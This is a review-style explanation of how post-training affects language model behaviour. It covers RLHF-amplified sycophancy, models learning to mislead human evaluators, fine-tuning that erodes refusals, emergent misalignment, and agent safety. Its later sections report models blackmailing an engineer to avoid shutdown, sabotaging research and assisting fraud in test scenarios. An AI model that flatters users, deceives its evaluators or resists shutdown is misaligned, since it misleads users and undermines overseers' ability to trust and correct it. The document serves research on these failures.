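In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) identified one way post-training can reinforce false statements. They used a reward that depended only on the final answer, not on human preferences. If a model wrongly places Mount Everest in Arizona while reasoning, then correctly names it as the highest mountain, the reward reinforces the whole response, including the false location.

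They trained six models in this way and used multiple-choice questions to test whether the models had learned the false claims. Recall of false claims from rewarded responses rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for false claims about questions outside the training set. The models learned claims they had retracted during their reasoning almost as strongly as the others. They also became 7.23% less likely to abstain on the facts they had got wrong. Multiple-choice recall doesn't show how often a model would state these claims unprompted, but between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false fact. A team that uses this kind of training on factual questions should check the reasoning as well as the answers, and measure how often the model abstains before and after training.

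## Misbehaviour that preference training can cause

Preference training can strengthen a fault when the people comparing responses tend to prefer responses that have it. The reward model learns to score those responses higher, and reinforcement learning then makes them more common. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this caused InstructGPT's excessive hedging, and a preference for longer answers can make a model's answers longer in the same way. The most studied case is sycophancy, agreeing with a user's stated or implied view even when it is false.

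Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it can. A sycophantic answer agrees and describes how the body supposedly converts muscle into fat, while a corrective answer says that this doesn't happen.

### From labellers' choices to the model's answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this example and trace the fault through three steps:

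1. When a prompt contains a false belief, labellers tend to prefer responses that agree with it over responses that correct it.
2. A reward model trained on their choices gives agreeing responses a higher average score.
3. RLHF makes agreeing responses more common than they were in the reference model.

They measure the labellers' bias on a prompt $x$ as an average of log-odds:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x)}\right]$$

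Here $y_1$ is a response that agrees with the false belief and $y_0$ is one that corrects it, both drawn from the reference model. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers' choices exactly and the reward model learns them perfectly, $B(x)$ equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. For example, if labellers choose the agreeing response 62% of the time for every such pair, this difference is about 0.5.

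The third step depends on the KL penalty. Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty's weight, so the formulas below convert their result to the usual notation, with $\beta$ as the weight itself. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model agrees with the false belief, and $p^*$ the same probability for the best possible model under the RLHF objective. Then

$$p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(M_1 - M_0)}{p M_1 + (1-p) M_0}$$

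where $M_1$ is the average of $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing responses, and $M_0$ is the same average over its correcting responses. Agreement therefore rises exactly when $M_1$ is greater than $M_0$. In words, sycophancy grows when agreeing responses are over-represented among the responses with high rewards. The same reasoning covers any behaviour that a program or judge can detect, such as hedging.

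Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing always earns 0.5 more reward than correcting. The ratio of $M_1$ to $M_0$ is then $e^{0.5/\beta}$, and RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by this amount:

| KL weight $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Agreement after ideal RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 98% |

Labellers who choose the agreeing response 62% of the time can thus produce a model that almost always agrees. The factor $p(1-p)$ limits this effect when the reference model already assigns a high probability to the correct answer. If the reference model agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward gap would raise the rate to 7% at a weight of 0.25.

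The direction of a bias is harder to infer from preference data than the example suggests. If labellers chose the agreeing response 70% of the time in 90% of comparisons, and 0.01% of the time in the other 10%, they would choose it in 63% of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds of choosing it would be negative, and so would the reward gap.

Rare high rewards can also reverse the outcome. Suppose agreeing always gets a reward of 1, while a correction gets 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Corrections average only 0.5, so with a very strong penalty ($\beta = 10$) agreement rises slightly, from 30% to 31%. With $\beta = 1$, the few high-reward corrections have much more influence, and agreement falls to 7%. The average reward gap therefore reliably predicts whether agreement will rise only when optimisation is weak.

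### What the experiments show

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses.

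Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Corrective responses scored higher on the rest, so these reward models don't generally give agreement a higher score. The instructions may also have changed the tone or length of the responses, and the researchers acknowledge that style could explain some of the gap.

They then split the prompts by whether agreement or correction received the higher reward, and ran best-of-N sampling on a separate SFT model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement received the higher reward and fell on the others. This confirms the predicted direction, although the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the responses. A checkpoint trained from the SFT model with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model. That comparison is closer to ordinary training, but it covers only one pair of models.

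### Whether people prefer agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for bias in human choices by describing each pair of responses in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF with 23 features and using these to predict which response the labeller had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors.

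That result doesn't show that labellers prefer false agreement, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI judge assess both the user's claim and how far each response agreed with it. They compared HH-RLHF with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment, which samples labellers from five countries to study differing values. The last two columns give the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less so:

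| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of that preference is harmless because it appears where the user is right. But Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, and even a modest preference can have a large effect under a weak KL penalty.

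Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. Chatbot Arena's result fits this conjecture but doesn't establish it, since the three datasets also differ in their prompts, labellers and instructions.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't necessarily prevent inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour agreement. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the instructions that emphasised them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the result shows a possible risk rather than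 a typical one.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

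The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable responses. These ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect causes the most bias.

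OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the model anyway. The trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether users liked the answers.

The case is consistent with the amplification account but does not isolate the cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it did not report an experiment that removed only the ratings reward. It described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that desirable aims such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

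### Sycophancy before preference training

RLHF can amplify only what the reference model already does at least occasionally. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, summarise early evidence on when in training sycophancy begins. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in base versions of PaLM with 62 billion or more parameters, and found that instruction tuning increased it. But the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

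Part of the disagreement may come from treating two behaviours as one: agreeing with a claim made before the question, and giving up an answer after an objection. Yao and colleagues tested both on multiple-choice questions, using 13 checkpoints from five open model lines. When they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question, every base model moved towards the claim, and moved further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When they instead objected to a model's answer without naming an alternative, base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model.

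Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found both behaviours before post-training in most of the 30 model lines they studied. They gave each model a moral judgement as if it were the model's own earlier answer, then had the user disagree. In Olmo 3 7B, disagreement at first raised the probability that the model would switch its answer by 24 percentage points. Within 2,000 steps after instruction data was added in the later part of pretraining, the increase was 59 points. Recent base models may therefore have learned from assistant-style text to give way when a user disagrees. Post-training then strengthened the effect in some model lines and weakened it in others, by a median of 11 points.

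Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three forms of sycophancy at each stage of three open models. "Social" sycophancy includes validating users' feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting questionable premises. All figures are percentages, and the final Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints had also been through RL with verifiable rewards:

| Form of sycophancy | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
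|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Dropping a correct answer | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Dropping a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Agreeing with an opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Agreeing with an opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
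| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise after SFT was 11.7 points, during Olmo 3's RL with verifiable rewards. Social sycophancy rose sharply between the base and SFT checkpoints in all three models.

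These models were all trained with DPO or a similar method on particular datasets. The results show that preference training doesn't have to increase sycophancy, but they don't contradict a theorem about what happens when the reward favours agreement. They also can't rule out an indirect effect of human preferences, because stronger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data.

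### Sycophantic demonstrations and neutral-looking pairs

SFT on sycophantic demonstrations can also make a model sycophantic, because the loss rewards copying whatever the demonstrations contain. If 62% of the demonstrations for a type of prompt agree with a false belief, a model that fits them perfectly will agree 62% of the time. But if labellers prefer agreement in 62% of comparisons, RLHF can push the model's rate of agreement well past 62%, to 98% in the example above.

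Yang and colleagues looked for sycophantic material in the training data by finding a direction in each model's internal activity that separated agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. SFT and preference examples activated this direction to a similar degree in two of the three model families, but training used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four datasets with the highest scores in each family were all SFT datasets, often ones built around personas. This evidence is only suggestive because the researchers did not retrain the models without those datasets.

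A more direct experiment shows that preference training can spread sycophancy even when the preferred responses aren't sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged models' correct answers to 1,000 exam questions. Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues found a much smaller change, probably because their test was tougher. It used up to four escalating rebuttals and already overturned 60.5% of correct answers after SFT.

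Half of Olmo 3's DPO data paired preferred responses from Qwen3-32B, a large open model, with rejected responses from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic on the same test. Blank and colleagues trained separate copies of the SFT model to find out whether this difference mattered:

- With these pairs alone, the sycophancy rate rose to 35%.
- With the preferred and rejected labels swapped, it fell to 0.6%.
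- With SFT on the preferred responses from the full DPO dataset, it rose by less than half as much as with DPO.

Individual preference pairs showed almost no sign of the problem: when exactly one response endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred response only 10.6% of the time. DPO seems to have trained the model on the general difference between the two models that wrote the responses, which included the larger model's tendency to give in to users as well as its better answers. Across 15 pairings of models, the ratio of their sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the results.

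This cause differs from labeller bias, because the labels mostly favoured correction. It also explains why the same training method can have opposite effects. DPO slightly lowered sycophancy in the released Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a wide pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses in that data with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled sycophancy from the SFT level.

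### Wrong answers that become more convincing

A model trained for approval might also learn to make its mistakes harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on programming problems and questions about long stories. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, then asked human evaluators to judge whether the answers were correct. The evaluators had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

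| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The figures for wrong answers cover only problems that both versions got wrong, so they don't reflect a change in which questions the model could answer. After RLHF, the story model was better at supporting a wrong answer with consistent arguments and plausible invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. Evaluators spent at least as much effort on the new outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

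In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far the experiment's results apply to ordinary RLHF. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. Training could therefore reward the model for arguments that sounded right, but hardly for finding the right answer.

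They reran the story task with the general reward model, using the full text, the newer Llama 3.1 and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They then cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model again, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn the task, but the fall in accuracy must have depended partly on something else, such as the older model.

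Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, though they found that about 30% of the programming problems had also lost part of their text. The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model after it is trained, but they are weak evidence that a well-built RLHF pipeline would have this effect. In the programming task, the reward also came from two simple tests rather than a model of human preferences. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

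### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model is an estimate of what people prefer, and training tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. Past some point, responses get worse as their reward-model scores rise, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this with a "gold" reward model in place of people, because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. The researchers optimised against other reward models and tracked the gold model's score.

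*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for reinforcement learning. With the constants renamed to keep $\beta$ for the KL weight, it is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold reward, $d$ measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. In terms of KL divergence, the whole gain has gone by about 7.4 times the distance at the peak. If $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, for example, the gain peaks at a divergence of about 7.4 and disappears at about 55.

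The same curve fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve based on KL divergence, but a quadratic based on $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall it describes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original experiments gave no explicit law for the size of the preference dataset. A team therefore can't calculate the peak in advance and should have people, or a judge not used in training, compare several checkpoints.

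Over-optimisation and labeller bias need different treatment. A larger reward model trained on more data may make fewer mistakes, but it will also learn labellers' preference for agreement more accurately. If the gold model also gave higher scores to agreement, those scores could keep rising as sycophancy got worse.

### Remedies and their evidence

When the reward favours agreement, a developer can subtract a penalty from it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that prevents sycophancy from increasing:

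$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda(x) = \max\{0,\ \beta\log(M_1/M_0)\}$$

The penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief. $A(x,y)$ is 1 if the response agrees with that belief and 0 otherwise. In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 0.5 at every KL weight, which cancels the reward gap and leaves agreement at the original 30%. Reducing agreement below 30% would require a larger penalty.

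Shapira and colleagues did not test their formula. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The penalty depends on reliably detecting both agreement and false beliefs. With a poor detector, the model could learn to disguise its agreement, or to disagree with users who are right. The penalty would also be hard to apply to flattery and emotional validation, where there may be no false claim to detect.

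Better labels address the bias at its source. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using a more representative group of labellers, and checking and rebalancing the data by whether users' claims are valid. The differences between their three datasets make it plausible that this would help, but they did not train models on rebalanced data. If the conjecture about shared mistakes is right, it could also help to have someone other than the prompt's author judge the responses.

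Relabelling won't help much if the fault comes from the models that wrote the pairs. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 examples in Olmo 3's dataset, choosing those most closely associated with sycophancy, and the behaviour hardly changed. When a judge instead selected pairs from a wide pool of models, sycophancy rose less than half as much as it did with the full dataset. Blank and colleagues recommend that the models writing the preferred and rejected responses have similar levels of sycophancy.

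A stronger KL penalty is a suitable remedy for over-optimisation because it keeps the model closer to the region where the reward model is accurate. In the sycophancy example, raising the KL weight from 0.25 to 1 reduces agreement from 76% to 41%. But no weight brings agreement below the reference model's 30%, and a strong penalty also limits useful changes. Labellers rated InstructGPT poorly at a weight of 2. None of these studies trained models at several KL weights and measured sycophancy, so the argument for using a stronger penalty against sycophancy relies on the theory and the best-of-N results.

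If the SFT model is already sycophantic, the KL penalty helps preserve the sycophancy, so the demonstrations need attention first. Jerry Wei and colleagues showed that SFT on synthetic examples can also reduce sycophancy. Whichever remedy a team chooses, it needs a test that doesn't depend on user approval, such as asking the model the same factual questions with and without a false suggestion from the user. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials looked good.

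## Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations and later training

A test of sycophancy or refusal measures one checkpoint on one kind of prompt. A developer may later train the model on more data, or a customer may connect it to email, files and other tools and let it work alone. Good behaviour doesn't always persist after these changes, partly because training can stop a behaviour without removing the underlying ability from the model.

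### Refusals after further fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took two finished chat models and ran ordinary SFT on them. The data included Alpaca and a similar public collection called Dolly. The researchers then sent the models 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the responses for harm from 1 to 5. These are the shares that received the worst score, before and after one pass through the data:

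| Model | SFT data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The system prompt was the same before and after each run, so it can't explain the rise. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have lost some of the effects of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness. Small sets of examples designed to undo the safety training did much more damage.

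Training on ordinary data worsened answers about fraud, malware and political campaigning more than those in most other categories, so an average over all categories can hide a serious loss in one. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

Adding safety data helped only partly. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, four times its rate before fine-tuning. The researchers expected this because RLHF had helped build the original safeguards, while they trained on the safety examples with SFT alone.

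Both models date from 2023, but *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) cites later studies in which training on harmless data also weakened refusals. In one of them, training on written-out reasoning made the loss worse. A team that fine-tunes a finished model should therefore repeat the tests of harmful and harmless requests, even if its data contains nothing sensitive.

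### Safety training and the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) offers one reason refusals are so easy to lose. It compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma and found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

A refusal usually opens with words such as "I can't help". After those words, even a base model tends to continue with a refusal. Training can therefore fit the refusal examples by changing the probabilities of the opening tokens and leaving most of the later ones alone. Lin and colleagues had found a similar pattern in ordinary answers, where a chat model differed most from its base version near the start.

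This would also explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Almost every Alpaca response starts by doing what the user asked, so SFT on Alpaca makes helpful openings more likely in general. If the safeguard depends mainly on how a response begins, a small shift there is enough to weaken it. The 2024 paper therefore proposes a fine-tuning loss that limits how much later training can change the early tokens.

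Another remedy is to make safety training affect later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. It measured how strongly each method suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. The staged models were also safer when a reply had already begun unsafely. However, the 200 responses resembled the training data, so the measurement doesn't show whether the effect on later tokens extends to unfamiliar requests.

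A model's internal state may still indicate harm late in a reply, even when its output doesn't. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers interrupted replies partway through with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, then examined the model's internal state at that marker. This state separated harmful from harmless replies more clearly as the replies got longer, while the signal was much weaker at the replies' own tokens. Models with "shallow" safety training may therefore be failing to act on information they have, which is easier to fix than if they lacked it.

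### What DPO changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the change that makes a model less toxic after DPO. They used GPT-2 medium, a small base model from 2019 with 24 layers. Each layer contains a block of 4,096 neurons, whose combined output is

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_{i} f(h\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the current token at that layer, and $f$ is a fixed function. The vector $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to $h$, and the neuron then adds $v_i$ to the model's running calculation. Some of these additions make particular words more likely.

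To find neurons that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state, which it did with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 neurons whose $v_i$ pointed closest to the classifier's toxic direction. These neurons promoted mostly insults and obscenities.

Lee and colleagues then ran DPO on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic neurons' parameters hardly changed, but small changes spread across earlier layers had moved $h$ to a region where those neurons responded less. When the researchers made seven of the toxic neurons respond more strongly, the score rose to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

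Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, dispute part of this account. They took four base models and set the 256 most toxic neurons to the activity levels that those neurons had after DPO, with everything else unchanged. If quieter toxic neurons were the main cause, this should have lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did:

| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
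|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

Most of DPO's reduction in toxicity came from slight shifts across the whole set of neurons. A little over half of the neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the rest moved it closer, leaving a net reduction. Some of the helpful shifts came from DPO increasing the activity of neurons that make toxic words less likely. When Yang and colleagues changed four broad groups of neurons that DPO had shifted in the helpful direction, toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far in Llama and Gemma.

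The two results are compatible. Reviving seven neurons shows that they can still produce toxic text, but not that DPO worked by suppressing them, because amplifying toxic neurons could raise toxicity whatever DPO had done elsewhere. Yang and colleagues also found the models' parameters almost unchanged, so their work supports the idea that DPO leaves the ability to produce toxic text largely intact, while correcting the explanation of how DPO reduces toxicity.

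Both experiments applied DPO to base models and measured toxic language, so we can't infer from them how a chat model's refusals work, or whether PPO and SFT act the same way. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty causes the small, scattered changes, but did not test this. A team running DPO can treat a low toxicity score as evidence of what the model usually writes, but not of what it could write after further training.

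### Narrow training with broad effects

Later SFT can cause new harmful behaviour as well as weaken refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model built for coding.

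Two controls help narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code wasn't enough. Fine-tuning on insecure code with an educational purpose did not produce it either, so flaws in the code weren't enough. The effect seems to depend on the assistant giving harmful code to someone who has no reason to want it. The model plausibly learned a general pattern for how the assistant treats users and applied it elsewhere.

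Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that training on bad advice could cause it too. Some of the advice was absurd, such as telling a person never to see a doctor, and some was technical and only subtly wrong. Every set of bad advice made GPT-4o more broadly misaligned than insecure code did, although the researchers think this reflects how they generated the advice. The subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than the absurd advice.

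That last result matters for anyone who reviews training data, because the subtle errors are also the hardest to spot. A company that tunes a model only to answer medical questions should check the training answers for accuracy and test the tuned model on ordinary requests as well as medical ones.

### From chat to agent work

An agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a database or an email account. It can do damage directly, whereas a chat model's harmful advice does damage only if a person acts on it. The requests that can lead an agent to do damage are often legitimate, and it shouldn't refuse them.

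Plaut tested this with 144 simulated tasks. In one, the agent is asked to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without being told the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and overwrote an existing order. An evaluator model gave it 3 out of 3 for helpfulness and 1 out of 3 for safety. The open models Plaut tried averaged between 1.23 and 1.80 for safety, compared with 2.62 for GPT-5. These open models tended to act at the first opportunity when they should have looked for more information. Developers had already safety-trained the four models he chose for further training, but this apparently hadn't prepared them for this kind of work.

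Plaut then trained those four with DPO on records of safer and less safe behaviour. After this stage, Qwen asked the user for the missing dose. A second round of DPO rewarded only helpfulness, and Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{helpful}}}{S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{helpful}}}$$

$S$ is the safety score after training for safety and then helpfulness ("both"), for helpfulness alone, or for safety alone. If those scores were 2.24, 1.40 and 2.40, for example, persistence would be 0.84, so 84% of the safety gain would remain. The actual average was also 84% at both KL weights tested. When helpfulness training came first, later safety training removed nearly all the gain in helpfulness.

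The experiments differ in too many ways for this seemingly good news to cancel out the results on refusals. Qi and colleagues used SFT and tested harmful requests, while Plaut used DPO and mostly tested legitimate ones. Plaut also can't rule out that his helpfulness training was weak. Across all the training runs, safer models were less helpful, even though the data included agents that were both safe and helpful.

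Anthropic found that its own models' good behaviour in chat did not always carry over to agent work. In 2025, it reported that Claude and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations. Training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from training on other skills, or the safety training might never have covered this kind of situation.

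They think the third explanation is largely right. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the great majority of the data for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour was ordinary chat-based RLHF data that didn't involve tools. This had been enough when people mainly used the models for chat. In the new experiments, better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, and further RL on harmlessness reduced it again, which would be surprising if training were rewarding the misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, so part of its good behaviour may have been tied to the character "Claude".

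The researchers then compared several kinds of SFT data on Sonnet 4. They averaged the rate of misbehaviour over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Data added | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
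| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of scenarios with about 1/28 as many tokens, although it looked much less like the test. In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only talks, without any tools. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no added data.

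Two other kinds of training carried over. The first was training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, before any SFT on conversations. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a separate experiment the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through RL. The second added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the chat prompts used in harmlessness RL. The model never needed the tools, but its scores on the agent scenarios improved faster.

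The documents may work by changing what the model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of intended values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values, so the effect of a set of demonstrations also depends on what the model learned before.

Training on scenarios that resemble the test is riskier. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. A team should keep at least one agent test that looks nothing like the training data, and should never train the model to do better on it.

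Kutasov and colleagues studied one company's models with that company's own tests, so other developers may get different results. Misaligned behaviour also persists. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer cases in which leading models, working as agents, sabotaged code or assisted fraud.

### How success in training can hide a failure

Training on one kind of prompt can even make behaviour worse on another. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe a model as a mixture of several ways of behaving, or policies:

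$$\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

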